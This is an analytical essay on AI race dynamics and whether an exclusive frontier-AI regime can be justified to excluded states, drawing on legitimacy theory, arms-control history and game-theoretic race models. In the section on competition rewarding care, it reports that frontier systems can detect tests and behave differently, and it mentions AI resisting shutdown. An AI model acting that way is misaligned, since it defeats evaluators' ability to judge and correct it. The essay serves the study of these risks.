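# The AI race as the alternative to an exclusive AI regime: does the comparison justify exclusion?

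## What does the argument claim, and why does everything depend on the comparison?

In an exclusive AI regime, or club, a few states are allowed to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), while agreements, export controls or force stop other states from developing it or limit how far they can go. The few would very likely include the United States and China, which hold most of the computing power, talent and capital that frontier AI needs. The excluded states would range from middle powers to the poorest countries. Nobody has built a complete regime of this kind, but parts of one exist, chiefly American export controls on advanced chips.

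States outside a club would give up a technology that may matter greatly to their income and security, so the club's advocates owe them a reason. Advocates often argue that the realistic alternative is an uncoordinated race among many states, which would be worse for everyone, including the excluded states. A race in this sense is competition in which each developer gives up safety or caution to avoid being overtaken. Two states can compete hard for years without racing if neither shortens a safety test to keep up with the other. Advocates fear that a race would end in catastrophe, meaning an outcome ruinous for developers and bystanders alike, such as loss of control over AI or a war between great powers.

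A club could be a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which a handful of states keep the technology and the rest promise not to acquire it, in return for help with its peaceful uses. It could also be a coalition that controls chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would stop any state without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing advanced AI chips. Or a government could control who uses the models that its own companies build, as the US government briefly did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. It lifted the order within three weeks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic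 to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

These designs exclude to different degrees. Belfield's chip agreement is open to any state that obtains the certificate, although he pairs it with a US-led project in which America and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs themselves. Some treaty proposals are hardly clubs at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that coalition members restrict their own frontier research and aim export controls at states outside the agreement. Unlike the members of a true club, they would give up much of what they deny to others.

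### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the race argument runs as follows.

1. Without the regime there would be an uncoordinated race to develop frontier AI.
2. Such a race would carry a high risk of catastrophe.
3. The regime would lower that risk.
4. Excluded states would therefore be better off under the regime than without it.
5. So the regime is justified to them.

Premise 1 depends on whether states would race if nothing stopped them. The presence or absence of an uncoordinated race today is evidence for or against it. Premise 2 needs an explanation of how competition makes AI development more dangerous. Premise 3 is true only if an exclusive club would end or at least slow the race.

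Step 4 does not follow from the first three premises. Suppose a club would halve the risk of catastrophe. An excluded state would share in that safety, but exclusion might reduce its growth, bargaining power and ability to defend itself. It would be better off only if the gain outweighed any loss, which premises 1 to 3 do not show. To reach step 4, we need to know how a race would affect states outside it and how exclusion would affect those same states.

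The move from step 4 to step 5 also relies on a principle that advocates seldom state, namely that an arrangement is justified to a party if it leaves that party better off than it would otherwise be. This principle looks reasonable when no one made the alternative bad, but much less reasonable when the party offering the arrangement did. So it matters whether the leading states created the race they cite, and whether a state that helped start the race may use it as a justification.

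### How the baseline decides the verdict

Saying that a regime makes anyone better or worse off requires comparing it with another state of affairs, called the baseline. The race argument uses a race baseline, meaning it assumes that an uncoordinated race would occur without the regime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an excluded state's prospects score 20 under a race, 40 under the club, and 60 under a looser form of coordination, in which states agree on common safety rules and no one bars anyone from development. Higher scores are better. The club is then a benefit of 20 compared with the race but a loss of 20 compared with looser coordination, even though its rules and its effects on the excluded state are the same in both comparisons.

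An advocate may fairly object that no one knows for certain what would happen without the club. If *q* is the probability that looser coordination would come about without it, and a race is the only other possibility, the excluded state's expected prospects without the club are 20(1 − *q*) + 60*q*, or 20 + 40*q*. The club's 40 is better only while *q* is below one half. On these figures, a defender of the club need not prove that a race is inevitable, but must argue, rather than assume, that a race is more likely than looser coordination.

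The leading states have more influence than anyone else over whether looser coordination happens. If one of them refuses to negotiate, *q* falls and the club looks better by comparison, even though the refusal gives the excluded states nothing.

### Which alternatives count

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Buchanan and the political scientist Keohane give the most useful guide to which comparisons matter. They ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the UN Security Council have a right to rule. Having this right means that an institution may make rules and penalize violations, and that those subject to the rules have reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. This standard is deliberately weaker than justice, because states disagree about what justice requires, and because progress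 towards justice needs working institutions, which makes it self-defeating to support only perfectly just ones.

They propose three conditions. The first, minimal moral acceptability, requires that an institution not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, which are those to physical security, liberty and subsistence. The second, comparative benefit, requires that it provide goods that states could not otherwise obtain, and do so well enough compared with the alternatives. The third, institutional integrity, rules out a gross mismatch between what an institution does and the procedures or goals it professes. One of their examples is a WTO that promised the gains of free trade to all members while its policies kept the weaker ones from sharing in them. A club founded to stop a race would also fail this condition if its members kept racing.

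The race argument appeals to comparative benefit, but that condition is more demanding than the argument tends to assume. According to Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's legitimacy comes into question if another feasible and minimally morally acceptable institution would provide significantly greater benefits, and states could reach it without excessive transition costs. A race is what they call the noninstitutional alternative. They note that all parties may agree that any of several institutions would be better than none and still disagree about which to choose. The example above fits this pattern, since 40 and 60 are both higher than 20. Showing that the club is better than the race therefore shows that some institution is worth having, but not that it should be the club.

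Under the same test, a critic also cannot defeat the club merely by imagining a better arrangement. A rival worth 42 would probably not count against it, because the advantage has to be significant. The arrangement worth 60 counts only if states could actually build it and the transition to it would be tolerable, so most of the real dispute is about feasibility.

Buchanan and Keohane also allow an exception that seems to fit the race argument. Their conditions for legitimacy are presumptions, so an institution that fails one or two of them might still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances if the noninstitutional alternative were "sufficiently grim". A race that ended in catastrophe would meet that requirement, but they also require that there be no feasible and accessible alternative arrangement, and that there be reason to believe the institution has the resources and political will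 to correct its deficiency. A club whose deficiency is that it keeps out most of the world would therefore need a credible plan to admit those it excludes or to make up for what they lose.

The excluded states' signatures may not settle the matter. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent shows much, because its participation is "hardly voluntary" when staying out of an institution would harm it seriously, and consent must be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy. A government that signs a non-proliferation treaty because it would otherwise lose its chip supply has not agreed that the treaty is fair. Buchanan and Keohane also think step 5 cannot rest on benefit alone, because institutions ought to do more than leave every party better off than it would be with no institution.

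Another difficulty is that outsiders can rarely check for themselves whether an institution outperforms its alternatives. Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if it persistently withholds the evidence outsiders would need to check this. This is a concern for AI because the leading developers and their governments hold most of the evidence on how close the developers are to one another and how much caution they have dropped. Excluded states would therefore have to take much of premises 1 and 2 on trust from parties that benefit from being believed.

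Buchanan and Keohane wrote about multilateral bodies whose design and major actions require the consent of states, which limits how far their standard applies here. A treaty on the NPT model fits that description, but an export control that one government imposes alone does not, at least not neatly. Still, it would be odd if a government could escape the standard by consulting fewer states.

### The case for the club

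The best support for the argument comes from the arms control history that Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) assembled in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They classify ways of governing a dangerous technology by who enforces the limits and at what stage the limits apply. The examples in brackets are their precedents and proposals.

| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
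|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research guardrails (the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA) | Technology caps (Biological Weapons Convention) | International verification (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime (NPT) | International monopoly (the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, which failed) |
| Deployment | Soft law (professional standards) | National standards (EU AI Act) | International regulation (WTO) |

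Many of the options in the table are no longer viable once military power is at stake. Professional disapproval will not restrain a state that expects a decisive advantage, and national standards do little when each country gains by undercutting the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues see four potentially viable regimes for states' military sectors: non-proliferation combined with norms of use (which they call NPT+), intrusive monitoring of development in every country, an international monopoly, and the de facto hegemony of whoever gets far enough ahead. They argue that NPT+ is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent.

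They test this against the apparent counterexamples. The great powers did ban biological weapons, but they already had nuclear weapons, which served the purpose better. The convention had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted deployment rather than development, and most of what it prohibited did not yet work. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and withdrew when the technology began to look viable. In a list of arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. By contrast, non-proliferation agreements do exist, including the NPT, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42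 states control exports of weapons and their precursors.

The reasons for this pattern carry over to AI fairly well. Great powers will support a regime that preserves their lead and resist one that erodes it. Cheating matters less, because the tenth state to acquire nuclear weapons shifts the balance of power far less than the first. Monitoring is also easier, because inspectors can track goods moving between countries without having to watch what happens inside each country. AI has an advantage over nuclear technology here because its supply chain has fewer manufacturers to monitor. By Belfield's count, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

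The points so far support the club's feasibility. The argument that it would also be good for the states it excludes starts from the fact that they share the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement to cap the computing power used in training, and expects them to press other states to join because the important risks fall on all of humanity, not only on the states that build AI. He sees a precedent in nuclear inspections, which states might otherwise have thought expensive or an affront to their sovereignty but accepted because they believed that nuclear war was a real prospect. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher.

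Several of Emery-Xu and colleagues' points strengthen this. If smaller states armed themselves with a new technology, they would tend to set off races with their neighbours and end up no safer. If AI makes it easy to cause mass destruction against which there is no defence, every additional holder endangers everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite researchers at a small drug company who used AI to look for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, many with predicted toxicity far above that of the nerve agent VX. Excluded states would not necessarily lose the benefits of AI, because NPT+ includes economic compensation and could let them use the models through remote interfaces. AI's economies of scale have already left small countries at the mercy of large ones, and probably will continue to do so with or without a treaty. On this view, a small state that accepts exclusion gives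 up its place in a race it was never going to win and gets a lower chance of catastrophe in return. Buchanan and Keohane, who are critical of great-power privilege, observe that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states' dominance inside institutions than from what those states do outside them.

This is a serious case that anyone who rejects the club ought to be able to answer, but it supports a narrower conclusion than step 5. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not conclude that the world should adopt NPT+. They judge it too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verification or a monopoly is the most feasible, which leaves at least two other institutional alternatives in the comparison. They describe NPT+ as a limited competition among the major powers, so it keeps some rivalry inside the club by design, and they think it insufficient for safety if the incentive to take dangerous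 risks never declines. They also think it probably cannot avoid a stratified international system. They expect the restriction to be difficult or impossible to sustain if excluded states need the same chips for their ordinary economies that advanced AI requires.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the NPT worked because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, gave security guarantees to states that complied and helped them with civilian nuclear energy. The NPT's record would therefore not support an AI regime that copied the exclusion but left out the guarantees. It is also uncertain whether today's outsiders share the belief that made the nuclear bargain acceptable. Finke finds public support for limiting AI plausible in countries with data, such as the United States and Britain, but there is little data from most countries.

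In the example with 20, 40 and 60, the lack of a precedent is a reason to lower *q*, the chance of looser coordination, perhaps to well under one half. It cannot be a reason to set *q* at zero, because the inspections on which the NPT relies also had no precedent when they were introduced. Finke notes that no international body had ever before obtained that degree of control through a voluntary agreement.

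## How could competition make AI development more dangerous?

Premise 2 of the race argument is that a race would carry a high risk of catastrophe. Defending it requires explaining how competition would create that risk, because competition does not make every product more dangerous. Flying, for example, is very safe even though airlines compete hard.

Competition is usually said to make AI development more dangerous by discouraging safety work, which takes time. A developer that tests a system for six months before releasing it, or sets computing power aside for research on how to control it, finishes later than it could have. If the first to finish wins a large reward, a developer that spends less time on safety is more likely to win it. If its system then escapes control, everyone is harmed, so the developer bears only part of the risk it added by cutting the tests short.

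Fear of a catastrophe restrains each AI developer less than one might expect, because everyone would share the harm. Investors usually do well to wait before taking an irreversible step with an uncertain outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, and finds that waiting is not the better choice there. The catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it does not affect either side's choice between moving now and moving later, which depends instead on the fear of coming second.

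### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Many later models build on it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI is used.

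µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but the gaps between teams are often several points. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how many precautions each team takes.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

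Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level *s*. The follower has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions, so it can overtake only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. By overtaking it would therefore get at most just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its own hurried system works. By letting the leader win it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower stays back as long as

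(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues report that the leader chooses the highest safety level it can without losing first place. That level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Only the dislike of losing differs between the two cases. Because the follower never finishes, the danger comes from the leader, even though it is the more capable team. Without a competitor, the leader would choose complete safety.

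If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is set at 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead. With two teams, the average gap between them is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the average gap between the best two falls to 1/6, and the average chance of disaster rises to 83%. Extra teams add danger here because they make it more likely that someone is right behind the leader. A team well behind the top two adds no danger, which matters for any plan to shut out latecomers.

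These percentages depend heavily on an enmity of 1 and are not forecasts. An enmity of 1 treats a rival's success as being as bad as a global disaster, and few governments would see it that way. If, compared with winning, a disaster were ten times as bad as losing, enmity would be 0.1 and the same formula would give two teams an average risk of about 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar correction in a later model, where the harm from an uncontrolled AI can exceed the value of winning.

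The model is also not evidence that a lone developer would be careful. In the model, the only downside of taking precautions is that a team may fall behind its rivals, so a team without rivals takes every precaution. Competition causes all the danger because Armstrong and colleagues left out every other cause, such as overconfidence or error.

### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that do not know even that. They think the second case is close to reality, because organizations know how much money and staff they have but not how hard the problem is.

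If the *n* teams have no information about capabilities, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es*. The same cut makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), again capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take greater risks.

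The formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always the safest condition, as it is in every row. Learning about a rival can increase the risk further, as in the third row, where it rises from 33% to 42%. In the fourth row, where there is less enmity, the same knowledge makes the race safer.

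A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But when every capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

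*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but warns that the results could show developers that they are falling behind their competitors and lead them to sacrifice safety to catch up.

That result is a poor reason to keep everyone ignorant, however, because it depends on the original model's assumption that the highest score always wins, which makes even a tiny lead decisive. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a lead improve a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. States that learn they are close still cut safety, but those that learn they are far apart compete less, and the second effect outweighs the first unless a small lead nearly settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager quote Albert Einstein, who later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb"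 had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see what the other has released but not what it is developing internally. A longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking mutual restraint more tempting. Knowing about each other's progress may therefore help two close rivals stop a race, even though the same knowledge can start one.

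Few studies have directly tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps with a higher immediate payoff. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were not safer when the maximum was higher, and their general attitude to risk did not matter. They chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

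Analyses the researchers had not planned fit the race mechanism better. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The response to the opponent appears throughout the analysis, but the effect of position is statistically significant only in some versions. Each player's unsafe choices also put only that player at risk, so the experiment did not test how people act when the harm falls on everyone. The results give modest support to the idea that one racer's recklessness makes others more reckless.

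### One prize and one finish line

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race has a single prize, and teams have less reason to race if the losers can share in it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) show this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding to the model a promise that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner has pledged half, and every team values the donations as highly as its own profits. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and the risk for two teams that know each other's capability falls from 67% to 42%. If the teams care less about the donations, the risk falls less. The remedy suits companies better than states, because a state can hardly share military dominance the way a company can share profits.

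Such dominance may also be unattainable. Mateusz, in a post written at the research organization Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could soon build an AI that let it impose its will on China without unacceptable losses. He notes that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, against opponents far weaker than China. If he is right, the winner would gain less than the racers expect, but they would still cut corners because they act on what they expect to gain.

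A large lead may not bring safety either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead always brings safety because the follower gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies a race that unfolds over time, in which a state that has fallen behind may gamble on a technology it has not learned to use safely. The trailing state waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's summary of the results, a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

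The finish line is another simplification. AI companies earn money from each model they release and then build the next one, and nobody can say which release would end the contest. Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no end, in which two firms earn profits for as long as they survive while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high enough that restraint is more profitable. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. Firms in a race without a finish may therefore restrain themselves once the danger is great and they recognize it, but it is less certain that states would respond as profit-seeking firms do.

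Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, keeps a finish line but assumes that safety takes calendar time. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the danger at every later stage, so slower labs are better prepared for each new capability. In Gan's figures, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Making every racing lab use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to about 54%. If this is roughly right, even conscientious racers would be in danger, because they would have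 too little time to build up safety knowledge.

The figures are illustrative, however. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research.

Gan also asks how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for first place and how much from each lab's disregard for the harm it may do to others. On the main figures, removing the contest before the other forces closes more than nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes the labs race as hard as assumed, so any racing that the other forces don't explain is attributed to the contest. The contest accounts for 44% of the gap when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% and the result is averaged over the order in which the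 forces are removed.

Slower development is not always safer, either. If the danger came only from using AI systems, and its rate didn't depend on their capability, delay would only lengthen the exposure. Racing is dangerous in Gan's model because much of the risk comes from training more capable systems, and because labs keep learning about safety while they wait.

### When competition rewards care

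In all these models, safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, although customers and armies also want systems that work. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a commenter argued this about the original model, saying that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. Competition would then push developers to be more careful, because a company whose AI deletes its customers' files will lose business to a more careful rival, and an army has little use for a drone that sometimes attacks its own side.

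A model that Fernández Domingos and Han built alongside their experiment gives this reply some formal support. In the model, successful strategies spread through a population of racers. With a maximum private risk of 10%, players who always choose unsafe development do best. At 90%, the most successful strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Competition therefore rewards caution when the reckless party suffers the consequences of its own failures. Airlines are in roughly that position, since a crash ruins the airline's reputation and costs it a lot of money.

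The reply holds for many ordinary faults, but it does not extend easily to catastrophic ones. Customers can punish a fault only if they notice it in time. If an AI books the wrong flights, its developer will lose customers within weeks. But no customers will leave over an AI that would resist being shut down only in circumstances nobody has tested. When that fault appears, it harms everyone, including the careful rivals who might have gained customers from it.

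Tests could help by showing buyers the fault in advance. But *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that developers might make superficial improvements that work on the tests and fail elsewhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Competition may then reward developers for systems that look safe in tests, even if they are unsafe in use.

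Competition can also make safety evaluations less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that evaluation loses much of its value if nobody can stop the development or release of a system found to be unsafe. They call this ability "capability restraint", and a developer with a rival close behind has less of it.

### Dangers outside the model

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Humans could lose control of the AI, a state could lose the race, and the race could lead to war. Armstrong and colleagues' model represents the harm of losing as "enmity" but leaves out war. It also assumes that loss of control can happen only if the winner neglects precautions.

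States that race also tend to hide what they are doing, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Racing makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research, although neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. Rivals can still cooperate on safety, however. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

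Having more racers also adds to the danger because developers will disagree about what is safe, and if any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Not all of these programmes were serious contenders, but a team that does not believe in the danger will not hold back as the followers in the model do.

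A race could lead to war partly by speeding up the automation of military decisions. As warfare gets faster, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and they may be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The temptation might be strongest for weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule out giving AI that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They grant that an AI might make more rational decisions than people, but it could also miss things that people grasp intuitively, and an adversary could manipulate it.

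AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but current measurements of AI capability are imprecise. As a result, two states could go to war because each believed it would win.

A government might also attack early to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as states have done in the past. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between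 the United States and China, and a race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

Even if superintelligence would not bring dominance, a government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage would have the same reason to strike first. If neither side gained such an advantage, Mateusz expects something like the Cold War, with proxy wars that could escalate and more destructive weapons on both sides.

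## Would states race if nothing stopped them?

Two governments that both expect a race to end in disaster have a good reason to hold back, so the danger of a race is not evidence that one would happen. The race baseline therefore also depends on the claim that states would race anyway if nothing stopped them. There are two rival accounts of the choice they face.

Accounts differ on whether states deciding whether to race face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint, so only enforcement that makes racing worse for a state than restraint can stop it. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and races only out of fear, so assurance is enough. Looser coordination, as an alternative to a club, is therefore much more feasible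 if states face a trust dilemma.

### Two payoff tables

Game theorists describe such choices by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to describe the case for racing, which they reject:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

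Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest to build superintelligence would have a different structure. Their printed table fits their own definition of a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read that way, it gives a state these payoffs:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

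A state now does best by doing whatever its rival does. This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both states hold back, and in the other, both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* is above one in nine, so Katzke and Futerman think that even far-from-perfect inspections could prevent a race. But that threshold comes from illustrative payoffs, and with some other payoffs a state would need to be much more confident that its rival will hold back.

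They choose such payoffs because the assumptions behind the usual case for racing also give reasons against it. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. If so, a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished, and an AI able to defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even an AI that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

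They also give an example in which a state would still race. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back if it thought China was less than 10% likely to build superintelligence, so the decision depends on what the American government believes about China.

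### How much trust does restraint need?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, present a model in which either game can arise in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

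A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − *x*. The higher chance is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also reduces the country's payoff by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Take invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*. The gain is then 20, and a country's payoffs depend on *c* as follows:

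| Shared cost | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

The two rows have the same prize and odds, but the first is a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust dilemma. The second row is still not very reassuring, because in this model a country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will hold back is at least two in three (the gain divided by the cost). If the cost were 200, a one-in-ten chance would be enough, so trust dilemmas can differ widely in how much trust they require.

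Countries can also revise their choices over time, so Abraham and colleagues study a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the cost is 10, that progress before AGI is worth the same at either pace, and that both countries will race for good once either has raced. Continued restraint is worth 60. A country that races first gets 70 on average if AGI arrives in that round, and 50 if AGI arrives later, because both are racing by then. A country therefore gains by racing first only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive in that round. The threat of permanent racing works only if each country can detect the other's racing, and it works less well the sooner both expect AGI.

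### Four outcomes between unequal rivals

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, allows one to be ahead. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. Dung is also an author, so the paper does not independently support his other work.

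Each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. If a state that paused wins, there is no catastrophe, but if a state that raced wins, the chance of one is 15%. The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power and research. It sets the odds of winning when both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely.
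- The cost of uncontrolled AI measures how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is doubt about whether superintelligence can be built. The greater it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's odds.

With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Outcome | Name in the paper | An example |
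|---|---|---|
| Both race | Preemption | Equal rivals, cost below 1.6 |
| Restraint depends on trust | Trust | Equal rivals, cost from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | Equal rivals, cost above 8.9 |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Subversion | Leader 88% likely to win if both pause or both race, cost from 1.4 to 3.6 |

In the last case, the leader will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. The laggard will probably lose if both pause, so it gambles. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will show restraint does not help, because that restraint gives the laggard a chance to win.

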